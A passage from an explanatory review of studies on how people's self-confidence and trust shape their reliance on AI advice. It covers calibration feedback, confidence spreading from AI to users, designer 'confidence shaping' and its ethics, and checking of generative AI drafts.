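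Before stating their confidence, people who had to "think the opposite" named details that might favour the other answer and the most likely reason they could be wrong. They were better calibrated and more accurate than the control group. But they found the exercise more complex and mentally demanding, which makes it a poor fit for quick decisions.

A betting method let people stake up to 10 coins on each answer, at 200 coins to the dollar. It improved accuracy but did not significantly improve calibration. Ma and colleagues suggest that the stakes were too small, but the payments themselves were also a problem. A right answer won the amount staked and a wrong one lost it, so the expected gain was:

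expected gain = stake × (2 × chance of being right − 1)

The expected gain from a bet is positive whenever someone is more likely to be right than wrong, and it rises with the stake. Someone who is 55% sure should therefore stake all 10 coins, just like someone who is 95% sure. The bets rewarded people for being right but gave them no reason to show whether they were slightly confident or nearly certain.

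The third method gave people feedback on 20 extra predictions. After each one, they learned the right answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. This improved calibration and accuracy without making the task less pleasant, but it took longer. It also requires cases with known answers, which are scarce in jobs where nobody learns for years whether a decision was right.

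People in the control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the "think the opposite" and feedback groups did, although the control group's confidence was less accurate. This suggests that people who need calibration are unlikely to ask for it.

Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their final experiment. Before everyone received AI advice, 57 people had the feedback session and 60 did not. Those who had feedback were better calibrated. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. Their under-reliance was lower and their final answers were more accurate, but their over-reliance was not significantly lower.

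These benefits may come as much from practice as from calibration. The feedback group had seen the answers to 20 extra cases, and their first answers were already 78% right, compared with 75% for the AI. Better first answers alone would reduce under-reliance as Ma and colleagues measured it. When people initially disagreed with the AI, the feedback group's final accuracy was not significantly higher. A control group that practised with the right answers but got no information about confidence would help separate the two effects. Feedback also improved results with Wiczorek and Meyer's better alarm, even though it did not lower overconfidence there.

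The feedback group made more errors than the others when the AI's confidence was misleading, meaning that it was confident and wrong or unconfident and right. The group made fewer errors than the others when the AI was confident and right or unconfident and wrong. Even a well-calibrated AI produces many misleading cases. In the set of 20 cases that Ma and colleagues built for their first experiment, the AI was right on six of the ten where its average confidence was 60%, and on nine of the ten where it was 90%. Its confidence was therefore misleading on seven cases, the six it got right with low confidence and the one it got wrong with high confidence. Because the other 13 cases outnumber these, going with the more confident party should help on balance, but not every time.

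### When the AI's confidence spreads to the person

Self-confidence can also change without any deliberate attempt to correct it. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes in three stages of 40 cases each, first alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence, and then alone again. The AI was well calibrated, with 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 80.4%. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

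During the second stage, people's average self-confidence moved closer to the AI's. Some of this change remained in the third stage, when the AI was gone. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched. Half of the participants learned after every case whether they had been right, and their confidence moved less. By the third stage, it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

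Moving towards the AI's level of confidence made most people's calibration worse. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% took them further from their actual accuracy. Only 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it would have helped them. At the start, people with higher self-confidence were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but this link had disappeared by the second stage.

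An AI's displayed confidence could make people less willing to take its advice. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time, thinks she is right 70% of the time, and accepts that the AI is right 80% of the time. If working with the AI raises her estimate of herself to 78%, she now thinks it leads her by 2 points instead of 10, although neither has become more accurate. Among people who had the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration rejected more correct advice and accepted less incorrect advice. Li and colleagues found less over-reliance among badly calibrated people, while Ma and colleagues had found more, perhaps because Li and colleagues counted only cases where the person and the AI had initially disagreed.

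*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of how AI affects people's self-assessment, calls this spread of confidence a robust mechanism, but the evidence is weaker than that implies. All participants in Li and colleagues' experiment saw an AI with the same average confidence, and most started below it. Li and colleagues accept that participants' confidence might have risen for another reason, such as wanting their own answer to win when the more confident party decided. They note that some participants who started above the AI became less confident, but people who give unusually high ratings in one stage often give lower ones in the next anyway. A stronger test would randomly assign people to AIs with different average confidence levels, for example 60% or 95%. The other experiment that the review cites for the mechanism found a different effect, that people over-rely on advice when they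 know it comes from an AI.

Agreement between a person's confidence and an AI's is not always harmful. *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) starts from the argument that poor alignment between the two limits how much even a rational person can benefit from the AI's confidence values. That argument is about individual predictions, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiment, people's average confidence moved towards the AI's and became a worse indicator of which people were accurate.

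### Raising or lowering confidence on purpose

If self-confidence is this easy to change, a designer might try to change it deliberately. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) distinguish this shaping from calibration, because shaping moves people's confidence to whatever level the designer wants, even one that does not match their performance.

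They used 2,420 decisions by 121 people to estimate how much shaping could achieve. Participants read short summaries of companies' calls with investors and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over three days. They then saw an AI's prediction, with a stated accuracy of 51% or 80%, and made a final choice. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's prediction when it contradicted their own.

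| Self-confidence | Stated accuracy 51% | Stated accuracy 80% | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% | 41.2% | 43.2% |

People who lacked confidence were more willing to accept advice from an AI described as barely better than a coin toss than confident people were to accept it from one described as 80% accurate. The stated accuracy made a significant difference only among confident people. This resembles Williams and colleagues' finding that trust affects people's choices mainly when they are self-confident, but it is the opposite of the interaction Patton found.

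Takayanagi and colleagues estimate that shaping people's confidence could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%. They base this on two comparisons. When the AI was right, people accepted its advice 47.6% more often if they were unconfident in their decision than if they were confident (41.2% compared with 27.9%). When it was wrong, they accepted its advice 51.6% less often if they were confident (20.9% compared with 43.2%). These are relative changes in how often people accepted advice, and the gain in correct answers would be much smaller. For example, if a confident person disagrees with the AI on 30 of 100 decisions and the AI is right on 15 of them, lowering her confidence on just those 15 would give her about two more correct answers.

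Even that assumes that confidence caused the difference. The experiment compared decisions in which people happened to feel more or less sure, without trying to change anyone's confidence at a chosen moment. The less confident decisions may have involved vaguer summaries or people who knew less about shares, and raising those people's confidence would not give them better reasons to reject the AI's advice.

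To test whether shaping was practical, Takayanagi and colleagues trained simple models to predict whether someone's confidence would be high or low. The best were right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also wrote each summary in positive, neutral and negative tones without changing the facts. People were more confident after reading the positive and negative versions than after the neutral one. But the correlation between confidence and strength of tone was only 0.22, so tone accounted for about 5% of the variation in confidence.

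### Whether changing confidence is manipulative

Takayanagi and colleagues imagine a market shock that makes experienced investors doubt themselves and follow an AI that is right 55% of the time, even though they would be right 65% of the time on their own. A system could detect this self-doubt and rewrite summaries in a stronger tone to restore their confidence. The same technique could make summaries blander to lower people's confidence and get them to accept more advice.

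One objection is that this changes people's beliefs about themselves without giving them any evidence. A person may then accept advice because a system has quietly made her doubt herself, not because she has judged the advice to be good. Ma and colleagues raise a similar concern about interfaces that nudge people towards a choice, and argue that calibration avoids it by leaving the choice to the user.

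A defender of shaping could reply that Anna wants correct answers and would get 10 more of them if her confidence were lowered. The summaries would stay factually accurate, and every summary has some tone. Takayanagi and colleagues changed only the tone because altering facts could make the text less objective and trustworthy. But readers reasonably treat tone as information. An enthusiastic summary suggests that its writer found the results impressive, so a system that adds enthusiasm to influence the reader's confidence also misleads her about the company.

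Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident people with less confident AIs, which raises a similar problem. Users learn something true if the AI really is less sure, but if a designer lowers the displayed confidence for their benefit, they come to judge themselves more accurately while being misled about the AI.

A useful test of a method is whether it would still work if people knew about it. Anna's results would still be good evidence that she is right 70 times in 100, even if she knew exactly why she was seeing them. An investor who knew that a system had toned down a summary to make her less sure would probably discount it. She could agree to such changes in advance, as someone might set her own watch five minutes fast, but that is different from a system making them without telling her. Feedback can also be misleading, because a designer can choose which cases to include. For example,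 the AI in He and colleagues' tutorial was right half of the time, compared with two-thirds of the time in the main task.

Lowering confidence also backfires when the AI is wrong. In Takayanagi and colleagues' data, unconfident people accepted right advice 13.3 percentage points more often than confident people did, but they accepted wrong advice 22.3 points more often. If confidence caused both differences, lowering it for every decision would help only if the AI was right in a large enough share of disagreements, q:

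13.3 × q > 22.3 × (1 − q), so q > 63%

An AI that is right 80% of the time overall can easily be right less than 63% of the time when it disagrees with the person it advises. For example, if the person is also right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, each will be right in half of the cases where they disagree.

Takayanagi and colleagues avoid this problem in their estimates by lowering confidence only when the AI is right and raising it only when the AI is wrong. But a system that could detect when the AI was wrong could correct or withhold the answer, so it would not need to influence the user's confidence. In practice, a real system would have to rely on the AI's confidence, which is why Ma and colleagues advise designers to check the AI's calibration before they try to improve the user's.

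When an AI withholds doubtful answers, it can make people accept less of the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found this effect among people who saw themselves as less expert. Their confidence in their own first answers did not detectably change, so a designer can alter how much people rely on advice without altering their self-confidence.

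The effects of shaping people's confidence could also outlast the AI. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence stayed closer to the AI's after the AI was removed, at least when they received no feedback. If a system lowers someone's confidence to make her accept good advice, she might also doubt herself in work that she does well alone. Ben's case shows how that doubt could harm her the next time a worse aid offers an answer.

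## Asking generative AI for help

Most of the aids described so far give short answers, such as a chess move or a prediction that a share price will rise. Generative AI, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, can write a whole plan, letter or computer program. Users decide whether to ask it for help, how much of its draft to keep, and whether to check it. Trust and self-confidence might affect each choice differently. If two people both ask for a draft, the one who rewrites it relies on the AI much less than the one who pastes it in unread.

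### Planning events with GPT-4

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured asking for AI help and keeping it separately. In early 2024, they had 200 American adults plan a staff retreat, an office recruitment event, a weekend camping trip and a dinner party. Before planning each event, participants rated from 1 to 7 their confidence in planning it, in generative AI's information for planning it, and in working with generative AI on it. The two AI ratings correlated at 0.77, so the researchers combined them. This combined measure therefore mixes trust in the AI with people's confidence in their own ability to use it.

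Participants then typed a plan and could press a button beside the text box to get advice. They could ignore the button, or use as much of the advice as they liked. The most complete plan for each event won $10. Everyone who pressed the button saw the same ready-made request and essentially the same advice, which GPT-4 had written beforehand. This kept differences in skill at writing requests from affecting the results, but nobody could ask a follow-up question. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the quality of these plans doesn't show what people could produce with a current one.

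### Whether to ask

People asked for advice on 81% of events. Of the 200 participants, 126 asked every time and 16 never did.

Colombatto and colleagues expressed the ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary, and used them to predict who would ask for help. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about 5.2, which would raise an 81% chance of asking to 96%. The same rise in self-confidence divided the odds by about 5.4, which would lower the same 81% chance to 44%. The two effects did not interact, so confidence in the AI predicted asking about as strongly in self-confident people as in others.

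This strongly supports the claim that people compare trust with self-confidence. The two effects are almost equal and opposite, so once the ratings are on a common scale, subtracting self-confidence from trust would predict asking about as well as giving each rating its own weight. Participants also gave their ratings before choosing whether to ask, so the choice could not have affected the ratings, as it might have in Patton's experiments. However, rating themselves and the AI just before seeing the button may have encouraged them to compare the two.

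### How much of the draft to keep

To measure how much of the advice people kept, Colombatto and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the advice and the finished plan. This method turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = sum of products of matching numbers / (length of first list × length of second list)

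In a simple version, the numbers are word counts. Suppose the advice is "venue, food, budget" and the plan is "venue, food, music". The texts share two words, so the top of the fraction is 2. Each list of counts has a length of √3, so the bottom is √3 × √3 = 3 and the similarity is 2/3, or about 0.67. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

When people asked for advice, 53% of their plans had a similarity above 0.80, compared with 5% when they declined it. Among those who asked, similarity fell with self-confidence (B = −0.03 per standard deviation) and rose with confidence in the AI (B = 0.02 per standard deviation). Again, the two kinds of confidence did not interact.

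These effects are small on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone's plan would otherwise have a similarity of 0.80, one standard deviation more self-confidence would lower it to 0.77. With two standard deviations more self-confidence and two less confidence in the AI, the similarity would still be 0.70. The results are statistically significant because the study had hundreds of plans, enough to detect small differences.

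The figures may understate how much confidence matters, because they cover only people who asked for advice, and many of the most self-confident participants had already declined it. Still, confidence seems to have predicted whether people asked much better than how much of the advice they kept. Participants' general opinions of AI and of their own planning, which they gave at the end, also predicted how often they asked but not how much they kept. One possible reason is that keeping a usable draft takes less effort than rewriting it, even for someone who plans events well. People who used generative AI more often in daily life kept slightly more of the advice (a correlation of 0.16) but were no more likely to ask for it.

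### When people already have an answer

Self-confidence seems to matter more when people have their own answer before they see the AI's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They chose an answer, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and then saw an answer from either the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DCNet, a specialised program for this type of puzzle. They could then change their own answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 76% accurate.

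In the 206 trials where students initially disagreed with the AI, the odds that they adopted its answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). They adopted the AI's answer in 82% of these trials when their confidence was 1 and in 36% when it was 5. Multiplying the odds by 0.58 four times would lower 82% to 34%, so the odds ratio describes the change across the whole range well.

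*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* presents this as an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned. The sample is small, and no student contributed more than eight disagreements. The students did not rate their trust before each choice, so the result cannot show whether they compared their trust with their confidence. Each confidence rating was for a single answer, so it reflects both how hard that puzzle seemed and how able the student felt.

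Even so, the contrast with event planning is large. This may be because a student who has already chosen a panel has to give up that answer to follow the AI, while someone who asks for a camping plan before writing anything has no answer to give up. Having people write a rough plan before they can see the advice would test this explanation.

### How advice changes confidence

In the planning study, people rated their confidence again after each event. Those who had asked for advice became more confident in the AI, and those who had declined it became more confident in themselves. But people chose whether to ask, so the advice may not have caused the changes.

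Colombatto and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 300 people, again using advice from GPT-4. They randomly assigned 146 people to receive advice on the second and third of four events, and the other 154 to work alone throughout. Among people who started with average confidence in the AI, those who saw its advice ended up about 0.24 standard deviations more confident in it than those who worked alone.

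The researchers also conclude that advice raised self-confidence, but average self-confidence afterwards was the same in both groups. The groups differed in how closely people's later ratings followed their earlier ones:

| Self-confidence before the event | Afterwards, without advice | Afterwards, with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below average | 0.79 below | 0.68 below |
| Average | average | average |
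| 1 standard deviation above average | 0.79 above | 0.68 above |

On these figures, advice slightly raised the self-confidence of people who had started with little and slightly lowered that of people who had started with a lot. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042) and did not carry over to the last event, which everyone planned alone. Before that event, people who had received advice were neither more nor less self-confident than the others. Two rounds of advice are too few to show what months of using AI might do to self-confidence.

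### Whether to check

The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice, such as transport for the camping trip or invitations for the dinner party. In the first experiment, 15% of plans by people who asked for advice included the missing step, compared with 30% of plans by people who declined it. Yet plans written with advice were more complete overall, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it.

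The second experiment made a fairer comparison by randomly assigning people to receive advice or not. People with advice included 18% of the steps it had left out, while people without it included 25%. Overall, plans were 56% complete with advice and 44% complete without it. The advice therefore helped people write fuller plans but made them less likely to think of the steps it had left out. People who declined advice in the first experiment wrote much less complete plans than people who received none in the second, perhaps because many of those who declined were overconfident or in a hurry. GPT-4 scored the plans in both experiments.

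A missing step is only indirect evidence that someone did not check. A participant might have read the advice closely and decided that a dinner for close friends needed no invitations. In both experiments, confidence in the AI did not predict whether people included the missing steps. Self-confidence predicted this only in the second.

In ordinary use, too, people seem to question AI less when it produces a finished piece of work. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week. When Claude produced something such as a document or a program, people gave more detailed instructions but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Some may have checked the work outside the conversation, for example by running the program.

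Written explanations can make checking easier for some tasks. In another experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. When it was wrong, students who saw only its answer found the right one 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for students who also saw its explanation. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, students who saw explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right answer only 16% of the time when the AI was wrong. This was the lowest rate for any type of support, though the differences in that experiment were not statistically significant. A reader can find the gap in a verbal argument by following it line by line, but has to turn a description of shapes back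 into a picture to check it. The two experiments also used different models, so the type of task may not fully explain the contrast.

### What workers report about their thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all used ChatGPT, and some also used Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini, but the published results don't separate the models. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with these tools and reported thinking critically during 59% of them. For each task, they also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in doing it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in evaluating the AI's output.

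Each extra point of confidence in the AI halved the odds that a worker reported critical thinking. An extra point of self-confidence multiplied the odds by about 1.3, and an extra point of confidence in evaluating the output by about 1.4. If a worker had a 59% chance of reporting critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI would lower it to 42%, while one more point of self-confidence would raise it to 65%. General trust in generative AI made no significant difference once the analysis included confidence in the particular task.

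These results do not measure reliance. Every example came from someone who had already used the AI, so the survey cannot show who chooses to ask. Critical thinking included setting goals and rewording requests as well as checking answers, and someone can think hard about a draft and still keep every word. Participants' reports may also be inaccurate. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it. A self-confident worker might also call a quick glance critical thinking when a less confident one would not.

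The workers' explanations suggest why confidence may not lead to checking. One sales representative used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to consider what it wrote. Fifty-eight participants said they found it hard to inspect the AI's answers, for example because they did not know the subject well enough. The people with the most reason to ask for help, those who doubt their own ability, may therefore be the least able to judge it.

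### Losing sight of unaided ability

People who start from an AI's draft learn little about how well they would have done alone, so they may misjudge their own ability. Biswas and colleagues' participants who let the AI answer for them had the same problem.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Of the participants, 238 could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others. They consulted it on about 54% of problems. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

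People working alone got 46% of their answers right. Those with access to the AI got 71% right when it was set to be accurate and 32% when it was set to be wrong, which averages about 51% if the two were equally common. Average confidence in the answers rose by about 12 percentage points with the AI, from 65% to 77%, although the AI was wrong about half the time and accuracy rose by only about 5 points.

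When people's trust in AI was one standard deviation higher, their odds of consulting it were about 1.6 times as high, and their odds of following its wrong answers were about 3.5 times as high. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the problems, so anyone who had caught the AI making a mistake would probably have rated it lower, which would strengthen the link between trust and following wrong answers. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the planning study, where confidence in the AI mattered far more for asking.

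AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films. They chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got these details wrong. Some newer models often answered the same questions correctly, so the results show how people respond to bad advice, not how often AI gives it. In an experiment with 812 people, those who had no money at stake gave these results:

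| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 30 | 76 |

When people won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they asked the AI an average of 4.9 times in six questions, slightly less often than the 5.4 times when nothing was at stake. In a later experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues showed the advice automatically. With nothing at stake, the share of "I don't know" responses still fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask.

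As with Wiczorek and Meyer's students, these confidence ratings describe answers that people gave with help, so they do not show how people rated their unaided ability. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measures this separately with a question about how confident people are that they could solve fraction problems without generative AI. It also has them predict their score on a six-question final test, so the researchers can compare the prediction with the actual score.
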